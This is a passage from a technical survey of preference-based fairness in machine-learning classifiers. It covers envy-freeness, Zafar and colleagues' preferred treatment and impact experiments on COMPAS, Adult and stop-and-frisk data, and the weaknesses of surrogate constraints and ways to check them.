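As the comparison with economics showed, envy-freeness becomes demographic parity if groups envy each other's approval rates instead of their rules. Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah (2020), in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, give each person $x$ a utility $u(x, o)$ for each possible outcome $o$. Write $h(x)$ for the outcome the classifier gives to $x$. Group $G$ does not envy group $G'$ if

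$$\text{average of } u(x,h(x')) \text{ over } x\in G,\ x'\in G' \;\;\le\;\; \text{average of } u(x,h(x)) \text{ over } x\in G.$$

The first condition requires that members of $G$, on average, value their own outcomes at least as much as a random draw from the outcomes in $G'$. The second condition, group equitability, requires the two groups to have the same average utility from their own outcomes.

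Hossain and colleagues recover demographic parity by giving everyone a utility of 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. The average utility of a group's outcomes is then that group's approval rate, regardless of which group evaluates them. $G$ does not envy $G'$ if $G$'s approval rate is at least as high as that of $G'$, so if neither group envies the other, their approval rates are equal, which is demographic parity. Applying the same condition only to people who would repay gives equal opportunity. Equitability gives the same two results.

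This works because everyone wants the loan equally. If one group prefers advertisements for savings accounts and another prefers advertisements for credit cards, a company can show each group only the kind it prefers. Neither group then envies the other, even though only one of them ever sees the savings advertisements.

Differences in how much people want a loan matter too. In a group of two people, one might have a utility of 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, and the other 0.6 and 0.4. If only the keener person gets a loan, their average utility is $(1+0.4)/2=0.7$. If the bank approves 60% of another group, a random draw from that group's outcomes would be worth 0.6 to the keener person and $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$ to the other, an average of 0.56. The first group therefore doesn't envy the second, even though its approval rate is lower (50% against 60%).

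Ruling out envy in only one direction also does not guarantee parity. If the bank only has to prevent group A from envying group B, group A's approval rate can be higher than group B's. Hossain and colleagues think such one-sided conditions may be desirable in some applications.

Envy of another group's outcomes is quite different from envy of its rule, which is the kind in preferred treatment. In the cut-off example, a single cut-off of 60 approves 40 people in group A and 75 in group B. Group A envies group B's outcomes by 35 percentage points, but neither group envies the other's rule because both have the same one. Raising group B's cut-off to 80 gives both groups 40 loans, so neither envies the other's outcomes. But group B now envies group A's rule, which would approve 35 percentage points more of group B.

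Hossain and colleagues object that a decision maker can evade preferred treatment by using a proxy for group membership. Their own condition prevents this because it depends only on the outcomes people receive. They add that their condition is easier to audit, since outcomes are often public and classifiers are often private. When people want different things, however, an auditor would also have to know their utilities.

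The same need for utilities limits what a bank or advertiser can do after training. Hossain and colleagues prove that, for two groups with no members in common, a method that never sees utilities can guarantee that neither group envies the other only by giving everyone the same outcome or the same lottery over outcomes. Otherwise, someone might value exactly the outcome they are less likely to get. Hardt and colleagues avoid this problem with their cut-offs because they assume everybody wants the favourable decision.

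Equal rates between groups do not prevent envy between individuals either. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) states that group fairness ensures envy-freeness among people who differ only in a protected attribute. The paper defines group fairness as equal averages, and under that definition one of its own examples contradicts the claim. In the example, six people apply for a loan, three from each demographic group, and two in each group get one. A refused applicant in one group differs from an approved applicant in the other only in the protected attribute, and so has reason to envy them. The proof assumes that group fairness would have given the refused applicant a loan or something equivalent, but equal averages do not determine which members of a group get the loans.

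## What the original experiments found

The evidence for the training method comes from experiments. Balcan and colleagues describe the technical results of the 2017 paper as "purely empirical", since it proves nothing about how close the trained classifiers come to the best ones possible. Zafar and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on each dataset:

| Classifier | Rules | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
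| Unconstrained | One per group | None |
| Parity | One for everyone | Equal acceptance rates |
| Preferred treatment | One per group | No group envies another |
| Preferred impact | One per group | Each group gets at least its benefit under the parity classifier |
| Both | One per group | Preferred treatment and preferred impact |

The classifiers were logistic regressions with a penalty on large weights, except in one test with curved boundaries. The researchers split each dataset at random into 70% for training and 30% for testing, repeated this five times and averaged the test results. They used the unconditional measure of benefit.

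The parity classifier had to equalise acceptance rates without using group membership, so the study tested only a strict form of demographic parity. It did not test equal opportunity. It also left out a pooled classifier with no fairness constraint, the natural comparison for preferred treatment, so the results can't show how much accuracy preferred treatment gains over treatment parity alone.

### Simulated data

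The first test used 20,000 artificial data points with two features. About half had positive labels and clustered around (2, 2), while the rest clustered around (−2, −2). The researchers then assigned each point to a group at random, with a higher chance of group 1 if the point looked like a positive example after a rotation of 22.5 degrees. Group membership and the label therefore depended on nearly the same combination of features.

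| Classifier | Accuracy | Group 0, own rule | Group 0, group 1's rule | Group 1, own rule | Group 1, group 0's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Parity | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Preferred treatment | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Preferred impact | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

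Guessing would be right about half the time, so the parity classifier did only slightly better than chance. A rule that ignores group membership can equalise acceptance rates here only by discarding most of the information that separates the groups, which also predicts the label.

Without constraints, group 0 slightly envied group 1. Preferred treatment removed this small amount of envy without visibly reducing accuracy. The demonstration that comes with *fair-classification* uses similar simulated data, but its unconstrained classifiers produce no envy. Group 0's benefit is 0.20 under its own rule and 0.19 under group 1's. The demonstration's accuracies are close to the published ones, at 0.84 without constraints, 0.56 with parity, 0.76 with preferred impact and 0.74 with both conditions.

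Preferred impact recovered 19 of the 30 points of accuracy that parity lost. Parity had wrongly accepted people in group 0 and wrongly rejected people in group 1, whereas preferred impact required only the wrong acceptances. It accepted 58% of group 0, although the exact condition required only 51%. Group 0's unconstrained rule accepted only 16%, so the extra seven points probably reduced accuracy more than necessary.

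The new rule for group 0 would have accepted 96% of group 1, compared with 86% under group 1's own rule. Satisfying both conditions therefore meant loosening group 1's rule as well, until it accepted 97% of the group.

A second simulation used 4,000 points that a straight line separates poorly. The classifiers were support vector machines with curved boundaries. Accuracy was 0.96 without constraints, 0.61 with parity, 0.93 with preferred treatment and 0.84 with preferred impact. Group 0 had more reason for envy than in the first simulation, since its benefit was 0.07 under its own rule and 0.17 under group 1's. Preferred treatment removed the envy, which lowered accuracy by three points and raised group 0's benefit to 0.15, according to a figure in Zafar's thesis. The preferred impact classifier also satisfied preferred treatment.

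### Reoffending, income and street stops

The three real datasets involve quite different predictions. ProPublica journalists assembled the COMPAS dataset to audit a commercial tool of the same name, which US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Adult is a standard set of income records. The third dataset comes from the New York police's stop-and-frisk programme.

| Dataset | People | Favourable prediction | Share with a favourable true label |
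|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 3,175 black and 2,103 white defendants | Will not reoffend within two years | 48% and 61% |
| Adult | 14,695 women and 30,527 men | Earns more than $50,000 a year | 11% and 31% |
| Street stops, after balancing | 4,869 black and 963 white pedestrians | Is not carrying an illegal weapon | 57% and 17% |

On all three datasets, when the classifiers were trained without fairness constraints, at least one group would have received more favorable outcomes from the other group's classifier. Adding the preferred treatment constraint fixed this with about the same accuracy, but the resulting classifiers did not satisfy preferred impact. Classifiers trained to satisfy preferred impact were more accurate than those trained to satisfy parity, by a wide margin on the street stops and a smaller one on COMPAS and Adult.

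On COMPAS, black defendants envied white defendants' classifier, meaning that as a group they would have received better outcomes under it than under their own. In the shortened version of the paper by Zafar and colleagues, the parity classifier's accuracy was close to that of random guessing. The preferred impact classifier was more accurate but left some envy. Satisfying both preferred impact and preferred treatment lowered accuracy slightly further.

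The paper plots the accuracies for Adult but does not give the numbers, and its text does not specify which sex envied the other. The plot's accuracy axis runs from 0.81 to 0.85, so the five classifiers differ by at most four percentage points. Parity reduced accuracy much less here than in the simulations.

Slides from a talk by Zafar and colleagues give exact figures for the street stops. The percentages in brackets are what each group would receive under the other group's rule.

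| Classifier | Accuracy | Black pedestrians | White pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.74 | 67% (34%) | 12% (22%) |
| Parity | 0.61 | 50% (50%) | 52% (52%) |
| Both conditions | 0.68 | 78% (76%) | 52% (33%) |

White pedestrians envied black pedestrians, the reverse of what one might expect from this programme. This happened because police found weapons on 15% of the white people they stopped and 3% of the black people. That difference may reflect police practice, if officers stopped black people on weaker grounds.

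The last row shows how the two conditions interact. To satisfy preferred impact, the rule for white pedestrians had to accept 52% of them instead of 12%. That looser rule would have accepted 76% of black pedestrians, more than the 67% their own rule had accepted, so the rule for black pedestrians had to become more lenient too.

### Balancing the street stops

The police recorded 84,869 stops of black and white pedestrians in 2012 and found an illegal weapon in 2,916 of them. A classifier trained on all these records predicted "no weapon" for everybody, so Zafar and colleagues kept the 2,916 stops with a weapon and 2,916 of the other 81,953. Giving more weight to errors on the rare label led to similar predictions, but they found losses of accuracy easier to interpret on balanced data.

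Balancing the data greatly widened the gap between the groups. In the full records, 97% of black pedestrians and 85% of white pedestrians had no weapon, compared with 57% and 17% in the balanced data. To equalise acceptance rates, even a classifier that could predict every label perfectly and use a separate rule for each group would have to misclassify at least 6.6% of the balanced data, but only 0.8% of the full records. Some of the large loss of accuracy under parity in this test therefore comes from how the researchers prepared the data.

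### Why both conditions did worse than parity on Adult

On the COMPAS and street-stop data, the classifiers that satisfied both conditions were more accurate than the parity classifiers. On Adult, they were slightly less accurate. The best possible classifiers satisfying both conditions can't be less accurate than a pooled parity classifier, because that classifier already satisfies both when it serves as the baseline.

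The proxies for acceptance do not exclude the parity classifier either. If both groups use its weights, the two sides of every training constraint are equal. For any given regularisation weights, the best solution to the training problem therefore has a regularised loss no higher than the parity classifier would have. That leaves several ways to lose accuracy:

- The convex-concave procedure may have stopped at a poor solution.
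- The classifiers may have had a lower logistic loss than parity but made more errors.
- They may have fitted the training data better than parity and the test data worse.
- The choice of regularisation weights may have contributed. The researchers ruled out settings whose classifiers failed the actual conditions on validation data by more than a small tolerance, and some of those settings may have been more accurate.

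Zafar and colleagues suggest that part of the loss comes from splitting the data, since each classifier learns only from its own group. This is plausible in general, but two of their other results count against it as the main cause. First, Adult has by far the most data, with about 10,300 women in each training set. The training sets for the street stops had only about 670 white pedestrians, yet the combined conditions were comfortably more accurate than parity there. Second, the unconstrained and preferred treatment classifiers split the Adult data in the same way and were still more accurate than parity.

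Small samples might do more harm when the constraints are tighter, and parity reduces accuracy so little on Adult that even a minor loss could make another classifier less accurate than the parity one. Still, the result shows that training can miss a better solution that is already available. A NIPS reviewer had asked the researchers to show that solving the approximate problem gives a good solution to the original one. A simple safeguard would be to keep the parity classifier whenever it is more accurate on validation data.

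### How other forms of parity compare

Equal opportunity can reduce accuracy much less than demographic parity does on datasets like these, where favourable labels are more common in one group than in the other. Another chapter of Zafar's thesis reports tests of equal error rates on COMPAS and on the balanced street stops, and some of these are tests of equal opportunity. In the table, the gap is the remaining difference between the groups' conditional benefits, in percentage points.

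| Method | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS gap | Street stops accuracy | Street stops gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.664 | 18 | 0.751 | 12 |
| Training constraint, using race | 0.653 | 3 | 0.743 | 0 |
| Separate cut-offs for each race | 0.661 | 1 | 0.734 | 4 |
| Training constraint, without race | 0.603 | 6 | 0.705 | 7 |

When the classifiers had access to race, they came close to equal opportunity and lost less than two points of accuracy. Without it, they lost about five or six points and the remaining gaps were larger.

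On the street stops, all three equal opportunity methods were more accurate than the classifiers that satisfied both preference conditions, which had an accuracy of 0.68. Preferred treatment alone was about as accurate as the better equal opportunity methods. These numbers come from separate experiments that may have used slightly different features, so small differences mean little. Still, the comparison shows that the advantage over parity in the 2017 paper depends heavily on which form of parity one chooses.

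Training a separate classifier for each group seems to have gained nothing on the street stops dataset, perhaps because the white group was so small. The single unconstrained classifier in the thesis scored 0.751, and the separate unconstrained classifiers in the slides scored 0.74.

Lipton and colleagues independently tested the group-blind parity method on five public datasets, using its developers' code. They compared it with group-specific cut-offs chosen to give the same accuracy. The cut-offs made the two groups' acceptance rates almost exactly equal on four datasets, while the parity method did so on only one.

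The exception was the Adult dataset, where women's acceptance rate was 31% of men's without any constraint, 29% with the parity code and 53% with the cut-offs. Lipton and colleagues note that the code relies on an approximation and often can't reach full parity on complex data. But Zafar and colleagues report equal acceptance rates for their own parity classifier on Adult, so the settings seem to matter. Even so, this method may explain some of the accuracy lost under parity in the 2017 experiments.

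The more recent *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* tests several ways of dividing people into groups on five real datasets, with a separate logistic regression for each group. It scores them on rationality and envy-freeness, which concern how well a classifier predicts for a group. A group's acceptance rate can rise while its predictions get worse, so these scores are not evidence for or against the 2017 results.

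### COMPAS and Adult as benchmarks

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica mistakenly kept a disproportionate share of reoffenders in its COMPAS dataset. The 47% reoffending rate in the 2017 study is therefore probably too high.

Other objections concern the COMPAS data themselves. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises a critique by Bao and co-authors, who argue that the recorded outcome is a biased measure of reoffending and that no reliable record exists to correct it. They also question how the data record race. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, cites advice from 2021 not to use COMPAS to demonstrate new fairness methods, because results taken out of context could distort the debate about criminal justice.

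Label errors undermine the accuracy comparisons most directly, because accuracy is measured against those labels. They affect the envy measurements less, because these don't use the labels, although wrong labels will still have affected the rules during training.

COMPAS may also be a poor setting for a preference-based test. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) consider parity an appropriate standard for sentencing, where unequal treatment or results may be wrongful discrimination.

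Adult has also lost favour. *Retiring Adult* (2021) proposed new datasets for fairness research. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) still includes Adult and COMPAS because they are the field's de facto standard benchmarks, but it acknowledges their problems and adds three tasks from Adult's replacement.

The Adult dataset is also weak for studying preferences because its favourable outcome is not really a benefit. Nobody gains from a prediction that they earn more than $50,000 unless somebody, such as a lender, acts on it. The $50,000 threshold gives 31% of men and 11% of women a favourable label, and a different threshold could change that gap and therefore how much accuracy is lost by enforcing parity.

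## When the training constraint is met but envy remains

The definition of preferred treatment counts approvals, but the training method adds up the positive parts of people's scores. The two measures can disagree about which of two rules is better for a group. Take four members of group A, with their scores under each group's rule:

| Member | Score under A's rule | Score under B's rule |
|---|---|---|
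| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Proxy total | 10 | 3 |
| Approved | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Group A's proxy is 10 under its own rule and 3 under group B's, so group A easily satisfies the training constraint. Yet it still envies group B, because group B's rule would approve three of group A's members instead of one.

Swapping the columns gives A's own rule the scores 1, 1, 1 and −1. Group A then gets three approvals and would get only one under B's rule, so it has no envy. But its proxy is 3 under its own rule and 10 under B's, so the constraint excludes this pair of rules. Training can therefore reject envy-free rules, including the most accurate ones, as well as accept rules that leave envy.

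The proxy equals the number of people approved multiplied by their average score. Let $m_{\text{own}}$ be the average score of the members whom A's rule approves, and $m_{\text{other}}$ the average score, under B's rule, of the members whom B's rule would approve. The constraint then guarantees only that

$$B_A(\theta_A)\;\ge\;\frac{m_{\text{other}}}{m_{\text{own}}}\;B_A(\theta_B).$$

When the two averages are equal, the constraint is exactly preferred treatment. In the table they are 1 and 10, so the constraint is met as long as A's rule approves at least a tenth as many people as B's would.

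Linear rules can produce these scores. If the two columns are two features of the applicants, A's rule puts a weight of 1 on the first feature and B's rule does the same on the second. Whether training would produce such rules depends on the loss, so the example proves that envy can remain when the constraint is met, but not that it often does.

### Larger weights, same decisions

Multiplying all of a rule's weights, including the constant, by ten multiplies every score by ten. No score changes sign, so no decision changes, but the proxy becomes ten times as large.

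Under preferred impact, this makes the constraint very easy to satisfy. The floor is a fixed number, so any rule that gives at least one member of the group a positive score can reach it just by scaling up its weights. The floor's size is also arbitrary, because multiplying the baseline's weights by ten raises every group's floor tenfold without changing the baseline's decisions.

Preferred treatment offers some resistance, because larger weights in B's rule help group B to meet its own constraint but make group A's harder to meet. Write $P_A(\theta_B)$ for group A's proxy under B's rule, and so on, and suppose all four proxies are positive. If the bank multiplies A's weights by $r$, the two constraints become

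$$r\,P_A(\theta_A)\ge P_A(\theta_B),\qquad P_B(\theta_B)\ge r\,P_B(\theta_A).$$

Some value of $r$ satisfies both exactly when

$$P_A(\theta_A)\,P_B(\theta_B)\;\ge\;P_A(\theta_B)\,P_B(\theta_A).$$

So if the bank can choose the size of the weights freely, the two constraints reduce to one, and a comfortable margin in one group can make up for a shortfall in the other. Even a cut-off that is openly harsher for one group can then satisfy the constraints. Suppose the bank uses the same credit score for both groups but requires 60 points from group A and 70 from group B.

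| Applicant | Credit score | A's rule: score − 60 | B's rule: score − 70 | B's rule, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 65 | 5 | −5 | −10 |
| A2 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| B1 | 65 | 5 | −5 | −10 |
| B2 | 95 | 35 | 25 | 50 |

At first, group B's proxy is 25 under its own rule and 40 under A's, which violates the constraint. After doubling, it is 50 under its own rule and still 40 under A's. Group A's proxy is also still higher under its own rule, at 25, than under B's, at 20. Both constraints now hold, although B1 is still refused a loan that A's rule would grant.

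Two parts of the training objective limit the size of the weights. The first is the loss. If every score is 1 or −1, multiplying the weights by ten raises the logistic loss on each wrong decision from 1.3 to 10 and lowers the loss on each right one from 0.31 to almost 0. The total loss falls only if fewer than about 3.5% of the decisions are wrong. The loss therefore discourages large weights on noisy data but encourages them when a rule separates the labels cleanly.

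The second is regularisation. Its penalty grows a hundredfold when the weights grow tenfold, but each group has its own $\lambda_z$, which sets how heavily the penalty counts. A small $\lambda_B$ and a large $\lambda_A$ allow large weights in B's rule and keep A's small, so choosing the two values partly determines $r$.

Requiring every rule's weights to have the same overall size would remove this freedom but not the first counterexample, where each rule already has a single weight of 1 and the score of 10 comes from the applicant's features.

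### A test on five datasets

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, ran the coupled training method on five datasets and found that it can violate preferences even on the training data. They define preference by accuracy, so each group's own classifier should be at least as accurate for that group as the pooled classifier and any other group's classifier.

They tested these comparisons on a held-out quarter of the data and counted a violation when the evidence against the group's own classifier was significant at the 10% level. The table gives the counts when every combination of sensitive attributes, such as sex and age, has its own classifier. With $k$ groups, there are $k$ comparisons with the pooled classifier and $k(k-1)$ between groups.

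| Dataset | Examples | Groups | Comparisons | Violations, coupled method | Violations, separate logistic regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 49,440 | 12 | 144 | 3 | 1 |
| Sleep apnea diagnosis | 3,016 | 6 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| COMPAS, any arrest | 7,168 | 6 | 36 | 2 | 3 |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 62,916 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| COMPAS, violent crime | 10,960 | 6 | 36 | 1 | 0 |

The coupled method had only seven violations in 268 comparisons, but real violations are hard to detect in small groups. Ustun and colleagues' own method, which minimises errors directly, had none on any dataset.

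The finding about training data comes from the Adult dataset, with 12 groups defined by sex, immigrant status and marital status. Ustun and colleagues attribute it to the surrogate loss, which can perform poorly for a group that has few examples or contains outliers. Training one classifier for men and one for women also left violations among the 12 smaller groups.

The study measured something other than favourable decisions, so none of this shows that the constraint on them failed. Suppose A's rule approves 60% of group A with 80% accuracy, and B's rule would approve 50% of the same people with 85% accuracy. Group A has no envy in the 2017 sense, but it does by Ustun and colleagues' measure. The constraint can even create this second kind of envy, because it sometimes moves a group's rule away from the most accurate one.

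The separate logistic regressions in the last column have no preference constraint, and they have five violations, compared with seven for the coupled method. Most of the problem therefore seems to come from the logistic loss that both methods use, and little from the proxy for approvals.

The criticism of the loss still holds despite the difference in definitions. Zafar and colleagues also want the most accurate classifiers that meet their condition. If a method gives one group a less accurate rule than one already used for another group, it has missed an improvement in accuracy, though the constraint may forbid that improvement. The criticism also matters in medicine, where patients want a correct diagnosis and the coupled method does not guarantee them the most accurate one available. But showing that the method leaves envy over approvals would require a test that counts approvals. The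 2017 experiments did count them, and the preferred treatment classifiers passed on all three real datasets, within a tolerance.

### Related evidence from parity constraints

Several studies examine how much a stand-in for the number of approvals can differ from the actual number. They concern parity, and none trains classifiers under a preference constraint, so their results apply to preference-based training only where the same mechanism operates.

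*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) begins with the covariance constraint for demographic parity, which limits the gap between the groups' average scores. Adding the same constant to everyone's score leaves that gap unchanged but moves the decision boundary, and can greatly change the gap in approval rates. The positive-part proxy avoids this particular flaw, because adding a constant changes which scores are positive and by how much.

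Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers with curved boundaries on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset and varied the strictness of the covariance constraint. Unless regularisation was strong, the strictness had no effect on the actual gap in approval rates. They explain that a flexible classifier can satisfy the constraint by greatly changing a few people's scores, which leaves most decisions unchanged. The positive-part proxy has the same weakness, since one person's score can add any amount to the total.

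They also examine the stand-in that Zafar and colleagues used for equal opportunity in 2016, $\min(0,\text{score})$, and apply it to demographic parity. It is closely related to the preference proxy, because

$$\max(0,\text{score})=\text{score}-\min(0,\text{score}).$$

On a toy dataset, this stand-in followed the actual gap more closely than the covariance did but was still far off, especially for classifiers that do not give everybody the same decision. This is the closest evidence from parity work to the preference method, but it is limited to a plot for one artificial dataset. Lohaus and colleagues did not include the stand-in in their experiments on real data.

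High scores like member 1's occur in real data. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) study the "surrogate-fairness gap", the actual difference in approval rates minus the difference calculated with the stand-in. They trace much of this gap to people whose scores lie unusually far from the boundary. These people made up 7.6% of the test data on Adult, 5.1% on COMPAS and 0.8% on a dataset of bank marketing calls.

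Almost all of them were on the approved side, where the positive-part proxy counts scores in full. Yao and colleagues list the function from the 2017 preference paper among the proxies that lack a fairness guarantee, but they do not test it.

In *Fairness-aware Classification*, Wu and co-authors derive thresholds for the two stand-ins that guarantee the actual parity gap stays within chosen limits. The convex stand-in limits the gap in one direction, and the concave one limits it in the other.

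Lohaus and colleagues found that these constraints often contradict each other. On their toy dataset, no classifier could satisfy both when the limit was 1.13 or less in each direction. A gap in approval rates can never exceed 1, so whenever a solution existed, the guaranteed bound on the gap was one that every classifier already meets.

The preference constraint built from these stand-ins rejects every pooled classifier, and it is also too strict for the four applicants in the first table. The concave $\min(1,\text{score})$ totals −2 under A's rule, and the convex $\max(0,1+\text{score})$ totals 6 under B's. Because −2 is less than 6, the constraint correctly excludes this pair. Swapping the columns gives the envy-free pair, but the totals are then 2 and 11, so the constraint wrongly excludes that pair too.

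### Stand-ins that level off

A stand-in that never exceeds 1 prevents one very high score from outweighing several approvals. The usual choice is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at a score of zero:

$$\sigma(w\times\text{score})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\times\text{score}}}.$$

A larger $w$ makes the curve steeper and brings it closer to a count of approvals. In the original example it gives the right answer even at $w=1$:

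| Measure | Total under A's rule | Total under B's rule | Constraint for group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual approvals | 1 | 3 | Violated |
| Positive-part proxy | 10 | 3 | Satisfied |
| Sigmoid, $w=1$ | 1.81 | 2.46 | Violated |
| Sigmoid, $w=5$ | 1.02 | 2.99 | Violated |

Yao and colleagues tested the adjustable sigmoid for demographic parity on three real datasets. It generally produced smaller gaps in approval rates than the unbounded stand-ins, and its results varied less from run to run. They warn that a very steep curve makes training harder because it is almost flat away from the boundary, so the gradient there is close to zero.

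In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) combine such curves with hard constraints, which the optimiser must satisfy instead of trading them off against the loss. Using Adult and a dataset of law students, they required one group's approval rate to be at least a chosen fraction of the other's. The trained models fell far short of that fraction with an ordinary sigmoid but matched it closely with $w=50$. A second curve, which smooths the corners of a ramp that rises from 0 to 1, came close even without the extra steepness.

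The steeper curves did not make training noticeably harder for the optimiser, but training took longer. On Adult, an average run on a laptop took 380 minutes with the second curve and 149 minutes with a covariance constraint.

A demanding fairness condition can greatly reduce accuracy even when the training constraint approximates it closely. When Khatti and colleagues imposed two parity-type constraints together on the Adult dataset, each with a required fraction of 0.8, accuracy fell to 75.7%, barely above the 75.6% achieved by predicting a low income for everyone.

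They also give a theorem that links the stand-in to the actual gap, but its bound is slightly wrong. According to the theorem, if the curve's value for every person is within $\gamma$ of 0 or 1, and the groups' average values differ by at most $\epsilon$, then the gap in approval rates is at most $\epsilon+\gamma$. For example, if everyone in one group has a value of 0.9 and everyone in the other has 0.1, then $\gamma=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.8$, so the bound is 0.9, but the actual gap is 1.

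Yao and colleagues state a bound of $\tfrac12\epsilon+\gamma$, but their proof loses a factor of two when it rescales the curve. Their proof requires a curve that passes through zero at the boundary, and the sigmoid equals one half there. The correct bound is $\epsilon+2\gamma$, because each group's average can differ from its approval rate by up to $\gamma$.

The corrected argument extends to preferred treatment, although neither group of researchers applies it there. Suppose the curve's value is within $\gamma$ of 0 or 1 for every member of group A, under both groups' rules. Each average is then within $\gamma$ of the share approved. If group A's average is at least as high under its own rule as under B's,

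$$B_A(\theta_B)-B_A(\theta_A)\;\le\;2\gamma.$$

With $w=50$ and $\gamma=0.05$, the assumption covers everyone whose score is more than about 0.06 from zero. If it covers the whole group, envy is at most ten percentage points. If a share $q$ of the group scores closer to zero than that under each rule, the limit rises by at most $q$.

The size of the weights still matters, but in the opposite direction. A rule that gives everyone a score of −0.001 approves nobody, yet its sigmoid total is almost half the group. An optimiser could therefore raise a low total by shrinking the weights. This is limited because shrinking them also makes the rule's predictions less confident and raises the loss. Using a steep sigmoid or fixing the size of the weights limits it further.

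### Counting decisions directly

Integer programming avoids stand-ins. For each training example, Ustun and colleagues use a variable that can only be 0 or 1 to record whether the classifier gets it wrong. The solver then minimises the number of errors. This is intractable in the worst case, but they often found the best linear classifier in minutes.

When preferences are based on accuracy, training needs no additional constraint to prevent envy. If a group's classifier makes the fewest possible training errors for that group, no other classifier of the same type, whether pooled or another group's, can make fewer. This argument fails when groups prefer more approvals, because training maximises accuracy, and even a perfectly accurate classifier may approve fewer of a group's members than another group's classifier would.

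The bank would therefore have to add the preference constraint explicitly. For each member $i$ of group A, let $a_i$ record an approval under A's rule and $b_i$ an approval under B's. With a large constant $M$ and a small positive number $\delta$, the conditions are

$$\theta_A^\top x_i\ge -M(1-a_i),\qquad \theta_B^\top x_i\le -\delta+M b_i,\qquad \sum_i a_i\ge\sum_i b_i.$$

Setting $a_i=1$ forces A's rule to approve person $i$, and setting $b_i=0$ forces B's rule to refuse them. A's rule therefore approves at least $\sum_i a_i$ people and B's approves at most $\sum_i b_i$, so the last condition rules out envy on the training data. Group B needs the same conditions with the rules exchanged.

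Ustun and colleagues fix the total size of the weights, which lets them calculate how large $M$ has to be. Fixing the size would also stop the bank from changing the result by rescaling a rule. But they train each group separately, while these conditions link the groups and roughly double or triple the number of 0-or-1 variables. Their experiments use integer programming only for accuracy-based preferences.

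*Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024), a study of integer programming for fair prediction, suggests that better formulations could help with the computation. Its formulation gives the solver a tighter approximation to start from, but still needs constraints with a large $M$ when the loss is logistic.

### Checking the actual benefits

The simplest safeguard is to count approvals on data not used in training. Zafar and colleagues did this in 2017, so their results do not depend on the proxy alone. They trained classifiers with many pairs of regularisation weights, discarded the pairs whose actual benefits failed the condition on validation data, and kept the most accurate remaining pair. This also guards against pairs that satisfy the constraint mainly through large weights. They allowed some tolerance because strict limits sometimes led to very different benefits, which they attribute to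 chance differences between the training and validation data.

This check is more reliable with a larger sample. Suppose that among 100 held-out women, 20 would gain a loan under the men's rule and 8 would lose one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided in favour of gains would occur less than 2% of the time, so the evidence of envy is strong. Among 25 women, the same proportions give 5 gains and 2 losses, and a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance 23% of the time.

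Ustun and colleagues use this kind of comparison, known as McNemar's test, for errors instead of approvals. They assume that a group prefers its own classifier unless there is significant evidence against it. They call this choice optimistic and justify it by noting that their classifiers already satisfy the preferences on the training data. The coupled method does not ensure this for approvals, so a bank that uses it has more reason to require positive evidence that a group is free of envy. The bank will often be unable to get that evidence for small groups.

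Lohaus and colleagues build the check into training, again for parity. Their method, SearchFair, adds a convex stand-in to the loss and repeatedly adjusts its weight until the actual gap on the training data is close to zero. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the gap changes continuously with this weight. So if one weight favours group A and another favours group B, some weight in between must favour neither. On six real datasets, SearchFair reliably brought the gap close to zero. Only one of the trained alternatives, a non-convex method, matched it.

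A similar adjustment would be easy for preferred impact, because each group has its own minimum approval rate. The bank can raise the constant in a group's rule until the rule reaches that minimum. Under preferred treatment, however, raising the constant in A's rule ends A's envy but makes that rule more attractive to group B, so the bank may have to raise B's constant next. The process ends at the latest when both rules approve everybody, which could reduce accuracy far more than going back to a pooled classifier would.

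## When groups want accurate predictions rather than favourable ones

Counting approvals makes sense when everybody wants the same decision, as loan applicants do, but much less sense for a medical test. A healthy person wrongly diagnosed with cancer gains nothing and may face surgery, while a sick person whose cancer is missed goes untreated. Even if the men's classifier would diagnose cancer in more women than the women's own classifier does, women have reason to want it only if it is right more often.

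Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, call a prediction "polar" when one end of the scale is always better for the person concerned, as with credit scores. Predictions that guide a patient's own treatment are often non-polar, because patient and doctor both need an accurate estimate to weigh benefits against harms. But medicine has polar predictions too. Patients waiting for a transplant want to rank high, and nobody wants a high score from a model that picks people for quarantine or involuntary commitment. For polar predictions, favourable decisions still seem a better measure of what people want than accuracy.

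The group that Dwork and colleagues imagined complaining in 2017 wanted a classifier that was more accurate for it and approved just as many of its members. Ustun and colleagues keep only the demand for accuracy. Let $R_z(\theta)$ be the error rate of classifier $\theta$ among everyone in group $z$, including people outside the training data, and let $\theta_0$ be the pooled classifier. Rationality requires each group's own classifier to be at least as accurate for it as the pooled one:

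$$R_z(\theta_0)-R_z(\theta_z)\ge 0\quad\text{for every group } z.$$

Accuracy-based envy-freeness makes the same comparison with every other group's classifier:

$$R_z(\theta_{z'})-R_z(\theta_z)\ge 0\quad\text{for all groups } z, z'.$$

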